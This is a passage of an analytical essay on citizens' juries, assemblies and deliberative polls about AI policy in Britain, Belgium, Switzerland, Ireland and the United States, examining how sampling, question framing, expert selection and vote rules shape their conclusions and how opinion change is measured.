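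Quotas improve these odds, but only for characteristics that the organisers record. Reserving four of 40 seats for an age group that makes up a tenth of the population guarantees that group a place. Organisers do not usually record people's views, so a quota helps to include a view only if it goes with a characteristic they do record. Even then, quotas help least on the smallest panels, which are the most likely to miss a view. Suppose everyone who holds the 10 per cent view is over 65, the over-65s are a fifth of the population, and half of them hold it. A panel of 11 with two seats for the over-65s would still miss the view 25 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent without a quota. A panel of 40 with eight such seats would miss it only 0.4 per cent of the time.

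These figures also assume that people who hold the view are as willing to take part as anyone else. If they are half as willing, perhaps because they distrust the organisers, a random draw of 40 volunteers includes none of them about 11.5 per cent of the time, rather than 1.5 per cent. Something similar seems to have happened with the Swiss right, whose share was well over a third smaller among those who volunteered than among those who answered.

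Organisers can avoid part of this problem by setting a quota on opinion itself. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two British citizens' juries on AI that did this in 2019. The organisers asked applicants how comfortable they were with computers making more decisions without human intervention, and tried to match the mix of answers on the juries to that of 2,074 adults in an earlier survey. In both the survey and the juries, 64 per cent were not comfortable. This method works only when organisers know beforehand which opinion matters, and on a subject as wide as AI they often won't.

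Even a perfectly random panel would be too small to measure public opinion precisely. If 24 of 40 randomly chosen people back a proposal and 16 oppose it, support in the whole population could plausibly be from 45 to 75 per cent. So conveners usually claim that their panels are diverse instead. The EPFL AI Center says it aimed for a group "as diverse as possible" and close to the population on a few main criteria. It relied on the survey of all 734 people who answered the letter for percentages. A panel's vote shows how many members agreed, and is valuable mainly for the range of arguments they had to answer before voting.

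### How the question limits the answer

The main processes have asked very different things.

| Process | Members | Question or task | Left outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| British juries, 2019 | 18 in each of two cities | Should AI systems explain their decisions, even if that makes them less accurate? | Systems that are both accurate and explainable |
| People's Panel on AI, 2023 | 11 at the end | Review the summit and the AI Fringe, and say how the public should take part | Nothing by rule |
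| Belgian panel, 2024 | 60 | How should AI develop in Europe, with what risks and opportunities, and what should Europe focus on for five years? | How the technology works |
| US deliberative poll, 2025 | 202 nationally, 52 from Colorado | Proposals from Colorado's law on AI | Generative AI |
| Swiss assembly, 2025 | 40 | Choose the most important issues and write proposals on them | Nothing by rule |
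| Brussels jury, published 2026 | 20 chosen, 9 at the end | How should an AI system share out electricity during a shortage? | Whether to use AI at all |

The American poll shows how the question put to members can exclude some harms from discussion. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* explains that members discussed the proposals in Colorado's law, which deals with algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people. Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank, says the law mainly targets "high-risk" systems, which make important decisions or play a substantial part in making them. Members therefore considered AI in the workplace, health care and housing. The agenda did not cover generative AI, the kind that writes text and makes images, so it left out deepfakes and chatbots.

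The Swiss survey suggests how much this can matter. Of the 734 people who answered, 81 per cent were very or extremely concerned about malicious uses such as hacking, and 77 per cent about deepfakes and disinformation. Biased or unfair decisions by AI systems came last of the six problems listed, at 50 per cent. Americans may well rank these problems differently, and the poll's results cannot show whether they do. But if their ranking is similar, the poll gave most of its time to the problem that worried them least.

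Basing the poll on a law gave the members definite proposals to vote on, which a deliberative poll needs. The lab also points out that most states had introduced bills on AI while federal legislation was lacking, so lawmakers elsewhere could use the answers. The drawback is that laws change, and in 2026 Colorado replaced much of what the members had considered. According to *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026), by the American law firm Arnold & Porter, the new version drops the special duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination and relies on existing discrimination law. Organisations that use the systems no longer have to write a detailed risk policy or carry out a long impact assessment.

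Many earlier juries kept to a single field. Pop Stefanija and Heyman list juries on AI and data in medicine, on biometrics and on the governance of data. A jury on medical AI can say how doctors should use it, but its report will not mention policing or jobs, however much its members worry about them. The combined conclusions of such juries are therefore an imperfect guide to the public's priorities, because they partly reflect which organisations had the money to hold a jury. Forums for developers tend to be narrow in a different way, because they concern products. Meta's forum asked 1,545 people in four countries how chatbots should develop and interact with humans, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI*. An industry-wide forum in November 2025 asked 503 people in the United States and India how companies should build and deploy AI agents, systems that act on a user's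 behalf, according to Stanford FSI.

The organisers of the Brussels jury asked residents to help design an imaginary AI system that would decide which households get electricity during a shortage. Pop Stefanija and Heyman, who helped to organise the jury, say they told the facilitators early on to discourage jurors from asking whether AI should do this job at all. The project existed to study AI, so a "no" would have been awkward. One juror wrote in a questionnaire, "Your process has a lot of bias on a lot of different levels", and named the avoidance of this question as the main bias. The jury produced seven principles, such as fairness and privacy, which the two researchers admit look much like the lists that experts write without any citizens. It is unusually honest of them to publish this, and other organisers may have given similar instructions without reporting them.

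An open question also has drawbacks. The Swiss members chose their own issues, which took much of the second and third days and left them one day to draft, debate and approve their proposals. The Belgian organisers asked for a vision of how AI should develop and steered members away from detailed recommendations, because they feared that technical points would soon be out of date. This gave members freedom but made the result harder for a minister to act on. A sensible compromise would be to ask a definite question and set aside time for members to say what it leaves out.

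### Accuracy or explanation: two British juries

The two British juries of 2019 met well before the public had chatbots, but they remain a useful case because their organisers recorded so much. The organisers recruited 32 of the 36 jurors through a job website and paid each juror £500 for five days. One jury of 18 met in Manchester and another in Coventry, with the same facilitators, reading materials and presentations.

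The jurors compared three imaginary systems:

- System A was less accurate than a human expert, but people could trace its reasoning from start to end.
- System B matched a human expert and gave a partial explanation. People could see which factors counted but not how.
- System C was a deep learning system, which finds its own patterns in large amounts of data. It beat human experts and explained nothing.

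The organisers set these accuracy levels to make the choice clear, not to describe real products. Jurors then voted on four uses: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, selecting job applicants, and deciding a criminal justice case that depended on whether an offender was likely to reoffend.

| Use | System A: full explanation | System B: partial explanation | System C: most accurate |
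|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Kidney transplant | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In health care, nearly everyone chose accuracy over explanation. One juror compared getting a kidney to winning the lottery, where you need to know that you won, not the order in which the balls came out. In recruitment, jurors doubted that there is one best person for a job, and they thought a rejected applicant could use an explanation to do better next time. They argued most passionately about criminal justice. Many distrusted the data behind automated predictions and wanted people to be able to challenge them, though some thought a machine might be less biased than a police officer. HeRC, a health research centre in Manchester, reports that most jurors accepted that an automated decision needs no explanation where people would not usually explain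 a human one.

This conflicted with the views of professionals who treat explanation as essential. Van der Veer and colleagues mention a survey in which 88 per cent of 170 doctors preferred explainable AI, but nobody had asked those doctors to give up accuracy for it. The Alan Turing Institute and Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, drew on the jury results in guidance that tells organisations to consider the setting when they explain a decision.

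The question assumed that people must choose between accuracy and explainability. The researchers note that a simple model is sometimes about as accurate as a complex one, in which case a hospital can have both. A jury that had heard this first might have asked for proof that the harder-to-explain system was worth having.

The witnesses are a more serious problem. In the health cases, jurors heard from people close to those affected: a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from the Stroke Association. In the other two, they heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems. Van der Veer and colleagues warn that this difference may have affected the results. It is hard to say in which direction. An applicant rejected by software might have made jurors care more about explanations, while a victim of crime might have pushed them towards accuracy.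 The gap between health and the other settings is so wide that I would be surprised if the witnesses explained all of it, but the study cannot separate their effect from that of the setting.

The juries in the two cities voted much alike on three of the four uses. On recruitment, Manchester split evenly among the three systems, while 14 of Coventry's 18 jurors chose System B. If only the Coventry jury had met, the organisers would have reported a clear public preference. Some of the difference is due to chance in who was selected. The discussions may account for the rest, since a persuasive argument in one city may never have come up in the other.

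### Which experts they hear

The Belgian and Swiss organisers took opposite approaches to expertise. The Belgians avoided an opening lecture because they thought it would set the framework for everything that followed. Members first watched demonstrations of AI in 15 fields, including health, defence and the media, and wrote down what they wanted to know. Speakers from universities, business and government then answered their questions, and at the last weekend another group of experts criticised the draft. The organisers left out how the technology works because they considered citizens' expertise to be "social and human, not technological". This approach let members choose the subjects, but the demonstrations also set a framework, because seeing a tool work is a fairly persuasive argument for it.

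The Swiss assembly began with a lecture by Marcel Salathé, a professor at EPFL, on the history of AI, how it works, the data and energy it needs, open models and Swiss initiatives. Two members of parliament spoke next, one from the Centre party and one from the Greens. Salathé spoke again the next day, as did Olga Baranova of CH++, an association that promotes technical competence in politics. Neither politician came from a party of the right, and people on the right had also been the least willing to volunteer.

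The jurors in Brussels heard from a computer scientist and a legal scholar. Pop Stefanija and Heyman had considered inviting people from local energy-sharing schemes, who would have known something useful about how neighbours divide electricity. They did not, because of logistics and their own assumptions about who counts as an expert.

Deliberative polls usually rely on written arguments and experts who disagree. For Meta's forum, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) gave members arguments for and against each proposal, in writing and on video. Members met in small groups on a video platform that managed the speaking queue, prompted quiet members to talk and intervened when people were rude. Each group then agreed on questions for a panel of experts with competing views. Members therefore don't depend on a single expert, but the organisers still choose the proposals and decide which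 experts represent competing views.

### Can the organisers steer the result?

Critics of mini-publics object that whoever chooses the question, the briefing and the speakers largely determines the conclusion. The Swiss assembly gives some grounds for this objection. Its main expert, Salathé, co-directs the centre that organised and partly paid for it, according to EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master*. One of the assembly's proposals was for lasting public funding for AI research, with EPFL itself and Apertus, a Swiss language model that EPFL helped to build, as examples.

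This does not show that anyone steered the members. In the survey before the assembly, 57 per cent of respondents had high trust in universities to develop AI responsibly, against 10 per cent for technology companies. Swiss citizens might have wanted to fund EPFL whoever gave the introductory lecture. But the organisers' choice of lecturer made it impossible to tell, and they could have avoided the doubt by asking someone from outside EPFL.

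A proper test of how experts and briefings affect a panel's conclusions would divide members at random into several groups, give them the same question and change only the experts or the briefing. None of the processes in the table did this. Each set of experts would need more than one group, because two groups in the British juries heard the same experts and still disagreed about recruitment. Members of the Belgian and Swiss processes left with a more favourable view of AI, perhaps because they lost some unfounded fears or because the speakers they heard liked AI. Neither process had a second group that heard different speakers, so the cause is unclear.

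Research on other subjects does not settle the matter either. *Experts and evidence in deliberation* (Roberts et al., 2020) is a case study, not an experiment, that compares witnesses at three citizens' juries on Scottish wind farms with those at nine other juries. Roberts et al. point out that organisers had little guidance on how to find witnesses, what role to give them or how to present evidence. In practice, organisers tend to invite people they know of who are available that weekend.

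An oversight committee is one of several answers organisers give to the charge of steering. The British juries had a panel of three knowledgeable people with no stake in the outcome, who checked the scenarios, witness briefs, presentations and questionnaires for bias. The researchers who analysed the discussions had no part in running them. Belgium's committee of experts met four times and could watch the sessions. It was also supposed to promote the panel at home and in Europe, which is a poor fit for a body that might need to criticise it.

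Opposing experts are another safeguard. The Jefferson Center, an American non-profit that helped design the British juries, describes how two witnesses argued, one for accuracy and the other for explanation, before the jurors looked at any cases. This works well when a dispute has two sides, but less well when there is a third position, such as refusing to use AI for a task, unless someone argues for it.

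Balanced testimony may not reassure the wider public. Már and Gastil (2021) ran a survey experiment on whether voters trust mini-publics and found that people were on average unsure or inclined to distrust them. Telling people about specific design features did not help. One result even suggested that they trusted a mini-public less when they knew it had heard balanced testimony from both sides of a partisan dispute. That is a single result, but organisers should not count on winning trust by advertising their safeguards.

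Many conveners also hire an outside firm to run the meetings, as the Swiss and Brussels researchers did. This keeps the convener out of the discussions, but in Brussels the people who hired the facilitators still gave them the instruction.

The Swiss organisers also gave the members an exit survey, which 39 of the 40 completed. Members rated the neutrality of the EPFL team at 9.8 out of 11, the Demoscan and Geneva team at 9.4 and the facilitation at 10.1. They gave 9.7 for how well the facilitators took account of opposing arguments and 10.4 for the final report. These very high scores are good evidence that nobody bullied the members or pushed them openly towards an answer. EPFL, which had the most obvious interest in the outcome, scored slightly higher than the team that designed the process to be neutral, but a gap of 0.4 among 39 people means little.

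Members can only judge what they saw. They cannot mark down a lecture for leaving out a risk they have never heard of, or notice that nobody invited a particular critic. They would probably give a good score to a fair-minded, likeable speaker who presented a one-sided selection of facts. People who have spent two weekends on a report they are proud of are also unlikely to call the process rigged, and anyone who mistrusted the organisers from the start probably ignored the invitation. The Brussels juror noticed the bias only because the facilitators discouraged a question the jurors wanted to ask. The juror made that complaint in a written comment, and an average score would not have shown it.

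Outsiders can more easily find what is missing, provided they can see the materials. The British organisers published their witness briefs and slides, so a critic can check what the jurors heard. Conveners could also publish the names of experts they considered and did not invite, and ask people who disagree with them to review the briefing before the first meeting. Both steps would cost far less than posting 7,000 letters.

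## How discussion becomes proposals: Belgium, Switzerland and Ireland

After hearing from experts, panel members have far more concerns and ideas than a minister will read. Most panels shorten the list in much the same way. Members write down their concerns, sort related ones into clusters and vote on which clusters to keep. Small groups then draft a text on each cluster, and the whole panel amends and approves the texts in a plenary session.

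DemocracyNext's *During the assembly*, a guide for organisers, recommends several rounds of revision and gives members the final say over the wording. It also suggests showing the draft to the commissioning authority so that officials can ask about anything unclear. This makes a report easier to use, but an official's question about a sentence can also signal to members that it is unwelcome.

Approval usually takes more than a simple majority. DemocracyNext says it needs 75 to 80 per cent support, and according to *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), assemblies often forward only the recommendations that more than 75 per cent of members back. In a group of 40, ten opponents could then block a proposal that the other 30 members support. With a high threshold, politicians can be confident that a recommendation has broad support. But the threshold also favours ideas that few people mind, so a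 new tax may fail where a call for better education about AI would nearly always pass.

Panels in Belgium, French-speaking Switzerland and Ireland each went through these steps under different rules.

| | Belgium, 2024 | French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | Ireland, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 60 | 40 | 24 |
| Meetings | Three weekends | Two weekends | Six online sessions and one weekend, then online votes |
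| Subject | AI in Europe | AI in general | AI in healthcare |
| Approval | A vote on each message | Plenary votes to settle the final proposals | 80 per cent at least willing to "live with" a recommendation |
| Result | Nine key messages | 20 proposals on five issues | 25 recommendations |

### Belgium: nine messages

After the demonstrations on the first weekend, the Belgian members discussed their reactions and how AI might affect their lives and jobs. For the second weekend they settled on eight themes: climate, health, the EU's position in the world, European autonomy, democracy and the media, work, education, and defence and security. They moved between groups so that each person worked on several themes, and they listed what they would and would not want from AI in each. On the last afternoon of the third weekend, after hearing the experts' criticism, members voted on each message.

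The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union published the nine messages in full. In brief, they are:

1. **Work.** AI should help people without replacing them. Any time it saves should go towards better work and more free time, not just towards cutting staff. A robot tax might pay for training.
2. **Learning.** Schools should teach pupils how AI works and how to question it. People in every profession should know enough to take over when an AI system fails.
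3. **The economy and power.** A few companies, mostly outside Europe, decide how AI develops, and this could endanger democracy. Governments also need to plan for lower tax revenue if AI replaces workers.
4. **Research.** Europe should invest heavily in AI for science and give researchers reasons to stay.
5. **The environment.** Regulators should weigh the energy, water and materials an AI system uses against its value to society, and penalise suppliers whose systems fail the assessment.
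6. **Deepfakes.** The law should treat AI-generated fakes as a high risk, with quick penalties for illegal ones.
7. **Europe's position.** The EU should invest more, decide faster, defend its values and build a common cyber defence.
8. **Global agreements.** The EU should lead talks on AI ethics, climate and social justice. Willing countries could start without the rest, as they did with the treaty on landmines.
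9. **Human in the loop.** People should take part throughout an important decision that involves AI, not just approve it at the end.

Health and defence were separate themes on the second weekend but did not get their own messages. Most of the health material moved to the message on research, as an example of what AI can achieve, and to the message on human involvement, where members wanted doctors to make the final decision. Defence also went under human involvement. Members said that people must remain responsible in war, but they could accept a machine's decision if humans controlled the data and instructions it received. This is looser than their general rule that people should be involved throughout, and a defence ministry could quote whichever passage supported its position.

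The organisers had asked for a vision rather than recommendations, but the members made many recommendations. For six of the nine messages, the report adds a list of "avenues to explore". These include a universal basic income, a minimum age for some AI applications, a European search engine, and a power to make companies withdraw AI systems from the European market if they break the rules. Such a list lets members put forward an idea without asking the whole panel to endorse it, but readers cannot tell how many members supported each idea.

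Tentative ideas also become firmer when other people summarise them. The members added a disclaimer to the message on the economy that they had not reached a fully developed view, and they proposed a separate citizens' panel on the subject. *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit* (2024), a summary on a German website about citizens' assemblies, leaves out the disclaimer and presents taxes on AI profits and work on a universal income as among the things the EU "needs" to do.

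The final votes were almost unanimous, but the organisers also recorded the objections, which many reports omit. One member thought that a "polluter pays" rule would mainly punish research and that it was unclear whether the polluter was the developer or the user. Another asked why AI should pay for its energy use when other digital services do not. Two members doubted that the panel knew enough to include any message on the economy. Another agreed with the message on human involvement but abstained because he felt he had been able to contribute very little to the debate.

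The organisers also tested whether AI could help with note-taking. They recorded some discussions and had a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 summarise the transcripts. The summaries largely matched the facilitators' notes, though a few lacked specific details. Such omissions matter because members may never get to vote on a concern that is missing from the notes. The test ran on Microsoft's software, and a Microsoft employee sat on the panel's oversight committee. These links had no apparent influence on the message on power, in which members named OpenAI as an example of a company with too much of it.

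### The gaps members saw in the EU's AI Act

The members' most specific criticism was of the EU's AI Act, a law that sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk. Belgium's foreign ministry, FPS Foreign Affairs, explains that the rules become stricter as the risk rises. Members were surprised to learn that the Act treats deepfakes as a low risk. They also thought that climate targets ignored AI's environmental impact. The organisers highlighted both complaints in a press release, *Citizens' panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics* (Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union, 2024), and concluded that "some distance" remained between citizens' concerns and the Act.

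The press release also incorrectly states that the Act does not mention the environmental impact of AI. The Act names environmental protection among its aims and requires developers of general-purpose models to document how much energy their models consume. But it sets no limit on that energy, and it does not require anyone to show, as the members wanted, that a system is useful enough to justify its footprint.

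On deepfakes, the members were right about the category but may have chosen the wrong remedy. The Act mainly requires people to disclose that an image or recording is artificial. A high-risk label would add duties such as testing and record-keeping, which foreign intelligence services and school bullies would ignore even if law-abiding companies complied. Quick penalties, more money for the police and better detection of foreign interference, which the members also suggested, address those people more directly.

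The criticism came too late to change the original law. According to Democracy Technologies (2024), the panel first met a few weeks before the European Parliament's final debate on the Act and was not meant to discuss any particular piece of legislation. Parliament had already voted when members approved their text in April. The organisers deserve credit for publicising the criticism, since the same Belgian presidency had just concluded the negotiations on the Act.

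### Switzerland: from eight clusters to five issues

The Swiss organisers learned about public opinion before their assembly met, from the survey of 734 people that they also used to recruit members. The EPFL AI Center found that 87 per cent of respondents had used at least one AI tool in the past year and 70 per cent had used ChatGPT or a similar assistant. Their overall feelings about AI were fairly evenly divided, with 37 per cent positive and 31 per cent negative. They agreed much more on rules, with 70 per cent wanting public authorities to regulate AI development strictly and 90 per cent thinking an AI system should always tell people they are dealing with a machine. Asked who should have the main responsibility for governing AI, 31 per cent chose the Swiss government and 27 per cent did not know. Only 7 per cent chose international organisations and 6 per cent technology companies.

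The assembly narrowed its subject over four days. On the first, members listened to speakers and began collecting messages for the report's preamble. On the second, they heard more experts and wrote down major issues in language an outsider could understand. They presented these to the full assembly and held a preference vote, which left eight clusters of issues.

On the third day, each group had to choose the five most important clusters and explain its choice. Groups could also propose merging closely linked clusters. The plenary merged some clusters and dropped one as a separate theme, although members could still use parts of it elsewhere. The members then split into five groups, and each group wrote one or two objectives for one of the remaining issues.

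On the last day, the groups drafted proposals for each issue, some addressed to society and some to policymakers. The plenary debated them, voted where it had to choose, and edited the final wording on a screen everyone could see. The plan was to keep two proposals for each audience on each of the five issues, 20 in total. The EPFL AI Center reports 20, but the published text contains only 19 numbered proposals because the fifth issue has just one addressed to society.

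The members' main proposals on each issue were:

- **The role of the state:** a national AI strategy, a new federal office to define it and carry it out, lasting public funding for research, and a part for citizens in checking the results.
- **Access and education:** public information about AI, help for people who become dependent on it, and more money for sports clubs, scouts, theatre and other activities that bring people together in person.
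- **Work:** a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, money for retraining from trade associations and unions, and changes to unemployment insurance.
- **Traceability:** a label that proves a person made something, a right for authors to refuse the use of their work by AI, and stronger copyright.
- **Responsible practices:** courses on data protection and scams from childhood, a law with an independent body to audit compliance, and a federal task force against cybercrime.

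Some of these proposals are specific enough for an official to start work on, but it is unclear who would pay the tax. The French text in the EPFL AI Center's *Rapport Assemblee Citoyenne IA 2025*, the only version members approved, would tax "prestataires", or service providers. That could mean the company that sells an AI system or the firm that uses it to replace its staff, and the choice would determine whether most of the money came from California or Switzerland.

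### What happened to the fear of uncontrollable AI

In the survey, 63 per cent of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI systems might become too powerful or uncontrollable. None of the assembly's five issues is about this concern, which is close to what specialists call loss of control.

| Possible problem | Very or extremely concerned | Where it appears in the assembly's text |
|---|---|---|
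| Hacking and other malicious uses | 81% | Responsible practices |
| Deepfakes and disinformation | 77% | Traceability, through a label for human-made work |
| Loss of privacy | 65% | Responsible practices |
| AI too powerful or uncontrollable | 63% | Preamble only |
| Job losses | 59% | Work |
| Biased or unfair decisions | 50% | No separate issue, though an ethics audit could cover it |

Another survey question asked people to choose up to two priorities for Swiss AI policy. According to the EPFL AI Center, 40 per cent chose preventing uncontrolled AI, more than twice as many as chose protecting workers from unemployment. Yet the assembly included work among its five issues.

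Some of this worry remains in the preamble, where the members say they do not want AI to make decisions in their place. They call for limits on the "autonomous decision-making capacity" of AI systems and for people to control AI rather than depend on it. But the preamble has a weaker status than the proposals. It summarises remarks that members made at the end of the assembly, whereas they formally approved the wording of the issues, objectives and proposals. It also does not name an authority to set these limits.

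One possible explanation is that the 40 members were less worried than the 734 respondents. Chance probably would not account for this. If 63 per cent of a population has a worry, there is only about a 3 per cent chance that fewer than half of a random group of 40 will share it. However, the members had volunteered to spend four days on AI, and people who do that may fear it less than others do. They also viewed AI more favourably by the end. The organisers could easily check this explanation, since the members had answered the same questionnaire, but their report compares the groups only on characteristics such as education and politics, not on their concerns.

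The merging of clusters could also be the cause. One of the eight may have been about control, and the plenary may have dropped it or merged it into the issue on responsible practices. But the report does not name the eight clusters, so the dropped one could just as well have been about the environment or something else. A list of the eight with their vote totals would show whether control reached the final round.

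Another explanation, though weaker than it sounds, is that the members were writing for Swiss authorities, who have little power over the American and Chinese companies that build the most capable models. The survey question was specifically about Swiss policy, and many respondents still chose preventing uncontrolled AI. The members were also willing to look beyond Switzerland on copyright, where they wanted an international legal framework. They could have asked their government to support a treaty on AI control, much as the Belgian panel asked the EU to lead global agreements.

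The experts may have unintentionally steered members towards subjects other than loss of control. The report does not list loss of control among the topics covered in the opening lecture or by the politicians, who discussed digital sovereignty, governance, data security and regulation. Several of the listed topics reappear in the proposals. But members also wrote proposals on copyright and sports clubs, which are not listed either, and a speaker may have discussed loss of control without the report mentioning it.

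The organisers seem to have paid little attention to this worry. Their executive summary gives percentages for concerns about malicious use, deepfakes, privacy and jobs, but omits the 63 per cent, although it is higher than the figure for jobs. Their news article does the same, but includes control in its list of political priorities. Both appeared after the assembly, so they cannot have influenced the members, but they give reason to wonder how much time the programme gave the subject.

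Other popular demands also failed to become proposals. Nine in ten respondents wanted AI systems to identify themselves as machines, but the members instead proposed a label for human work, which would not make a chatbot identify itself. In the preamble, they say everyone should be free not to use AI, but no proposal would guarantee that. Since this happened to several principles, not only the one about control, the narrowing process probably played a part. Members had to write objectives in practical terms, and it is much easier to name a practical step against job losses than against an AI system that nobody can stop. That requirement does not explain why control was not among the five issues, because members chose the issues before they wrote the objectives.

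The report therefore shows only that the members shared some version of the worry and did not turn it into a proposal. Nobody outside the room can tell which of these causes mattered most. The 20 proposals are not evidence that the Swiss public does not care about losing control of AI.

### Ireland: a jury on healthcare

The Irish jury had a much narrower subject. The Irish Platform for Patient Organisations, Science and Industry (IPPOSI) asked 24 people whether Ireland should use more AI in healthcare. It had already held juries on access to health information in 2021 and genomics in 2022. Research Ireland's *Creating a 'learning' health system* records a public grant of €59,976 for the jury on AI. RTÉ, the national broadcaster, reported that any adult living in Ireland could apply. The organisers drew the jurors at random from 371 applicants, using census data to balance the group. Because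 jurors had to apply, all of them had noticed the call and wanted to take part.

*IPPOSI Citizens' Jury on AI in Healthcare* (Saintraint, 2025) describes how jurors questioned experts in six online sessions, starting in September 2024. In November they met for a weekend in Tallaght, near Dublin, where they drafted recommendations in small groups and revised them as a full group. They approved 19 that weekend and six more in an online vote in December.

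The jurors voted on a five-point scale: love it, like it, live with it, lament it or loathe it. A recommendation passed if at least 80 per cent chose one of the first three. With all 24 voting, it needed 20 votes, so any five jurors could block it. Unlike a yes-or-no vote, the scale separates people who object from people who are merely unenthusiastic. But a recommendation could pass without any juror loving it, so a minister would need the full results to know which ones the jurors strongly supported.

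The jurors' main recommendation was a regulator for AI in healthcare with powers set out in law. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* reports that the regulator would license those using AI, set standards for them, monitor how they handle data, publish reports on compliance and impose penalties. The jurors also wanted a separate commissioner to inform the public, look for ways to improve compliance and handle complaints. They asked for contingency plans in case AI systems fail, and for a national strategy by 2026.

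RTÉ's *Call for independent regulator of AI's role in healthcare* says the jurors supported the early use of low-risk AI tools, with people monitoring them, to relieve pressure on the health service. They also accepted that the health service could include patients' data in AI training by default, provided it told people clearly and let them opt out. This is a real concession on privacy, because many patients never get round to opting out. The Belgian panel also liked the idea of pooling health data, but only if the data was anonymous and companies could not see it.

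The jurors wanted patients to know when AI plays a part in their care and, "where feasible", to be able to choose diagnosis or treatment without it. How often patients would have that choice depends on what counts as feasible. If a hospital comes to rely on AI to read its scans, keeping enough radiologists for patients who refuse it will cost money and may lengthen the waiting list for everyone else. The British jurors of 2019 had to choose between accuracy and explanation, and nearly all preferred accuracy in medicine. It would have been just as useful for the Irish jurors to vote on how much delay or expense the right to refuse AI would justify.

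Because the jurors were dealing with one health service, they could give the regulator and the commissioner different jobs. The single focus also gave them a direct connection to that service through Richard Greene, its chief clinical information officer, who sat on the jury's oversight panel. Greene publicly welcomed the emphasis on human care. His involvement may help the recommendations get adopted, but it is a little awkward for a senior official to oversee a jury whose advice concerns his own employer.

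### What the three groups agreed on

All three groups wanted people to keep control of important decisions. The Belgians made this one of their nine messages, the Swiss put it in their preamble, and the Irish jurors based their report on the belief that AI should work alongside humans and never replace them. Agreement between separate groups in three countries is reasonably good evidence that the idea has wide appeal. But the Belgians may have taken it partly from their briefing. They had heard a presentation on the AI Act, and they noted in their report that the rules on AI already included the principle of a "human in the loop".

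The three panels also agreed that people should be able to tell when AI is involved, but they differed on who should be responsible for this. The Belgians wanted labels on AI-generated images, which puts the burden on whoever makes or publishes them. The Irish jurors wanted the health service to inform patients. The Swiss wanted human authors to prove that their work is their own. This seems unfair to those authors, since the label is meant to help them, but it may be easier to enforce because honest authors have a reason to cooperate.

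Education, training and equal access to AI appear in all three reports. None of the groups called for a halt to AI development. The Irish jurors wanted low-risk tools in use early. The Belgians and the Swiss wanted more public money for research and thought politicians were moving too slowly. They also suggested taxing companies that profit from AI or use it to replace workers, as Britain's People's Panel had proposed with its training fund.

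Several differences between the panels follow from the questions they were given. Only the Belgians, whose subject was Europe as a whole, discussed war, monopolies and global agreements at any length. They were also the only group to give the environment its own message, while the Swiss mentioned it only as something the public should learn about. Only the Swiss asked for more money for sports clubs and theatres, so that people would keep spending time together. Only the Irish jurors proposed a commissioner to whom the public could complain about AI.

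## How deliberative polls measure changes of opinion

The reports from Belgium, Switzerland and Ireland record what members agreed on at the end. It is much harder to tell from them how far the process changed anyone's mind, because a member who wanted a regulator all along votes the same way as one who came to support it on the last day. Deliberative polls measure that change directly. According to Participedia's *America in One Room* (2024), Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and its partners have run more than 150 of them in over 50 countries and jurisdictions.

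### From the first survey to the second

*Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) describes how Stanford runs its polls online. Polling firms recruit a sample that resembles the population, and the organisers randomly assign people to take part or to join a control group. Everyone first answers a survey, rating proposals from 0 to 10 or choosing "no opinion". The participants then receive a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal, while the control group usually receives nothing.

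The participants then meet on the video platform that Meta's forum used, in groups of about 5 to 12, and discuss three to six proposals per session. The software limits each turn to 45 seconds, and the group can vote to move on. In face-to-face polls, trained moderators lead the groups. After the groups have questioned the experts, the participants and the controls answer the original survey again. Participants do this privately, so they don't have to explain a change of mind to their group. The industry-wide forum that Stanford FSI describes used the same method.

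### Subtracting the change that would have happened anyway

To find the effect of the process, researchers subtract the controls' change, which might reflect a scandal in the news, from the participants' change:

Effect = (participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before)

A Norwegian poll from 2022 shows how this works. In *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024) asked people whether the state should use AI in three kinds of decision, including where to settle refugees. Answers ran from 1 (oppose very strongly) to 7 (support very strongly). On refugee settlement, participants' average support rose from 4.278 to 5.224, a gain of 0.946, while the controls' average rose from 4.188 to 4.256, a gain of 0.068 (study supplement, *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector*, 2024). The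 effect is the difference between the two gains, 0.878 points.

The controls' answers barely changed in that case, but sometimes they do. Answering a survey makes some people think about the subject, and they may answer differently the next time even if they have learned nothing new. Goyal and colleagues found this in the forum on chatbots that Meta sponsored in 2023. On the typical question, the variance of the participants' answers, a standard measure of spread, fell by 9.3 per cent. But it also fell by 5.8 per cent among the controls, who had not taken part in the discussion. Without a control group, the organisers could have attributed the whole fall to the discussion.

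Extreme opinions also seem to soften for purely statistical reasons. Someone who gives a proposal the top score of 10 on a whim can only give it the same score or a lower one next time. Goyal and colleagues measured this drift towards the middle on a scale where 0 means no drift and people answering at random would score about 0.71. Participants in the 2023 forum scored 0.56 and controls 0.53. Most of the moderation in a simple before-and-after comparison would therefore have appeared without discussion, though discussion may well moderate people's views too.

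The formula also misses changes that cancel out, because it uses only averages. If 100 people raise their rating by two points and another 100 lower theirs by two, the average stays the same, although 200 people have changed their minds. To detect such changes, Goyal and colleagues compared every pair of people and checked whether the one who had favoured a proposal more still did so afterwards. On the typical question, roughly 34 per cent of pairs of participants had swapped places, against 31 per cent of pairs of controls. Discussion reshuffled opinions on 41 of the 44 questions, but the difference from the controls was small compared with the ordinary inconsistency of people's answers.

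Subtracting the controls' change also works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the discussion. Random assignment makes this likely at the start. But attending several sessions takes much more commitment than filling in two surveys, so the participants who stay to the end may be more interested in the subject, or more open to persuasion, than the controls who complete both surveys.

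### Norway: more support for AI in public decisions

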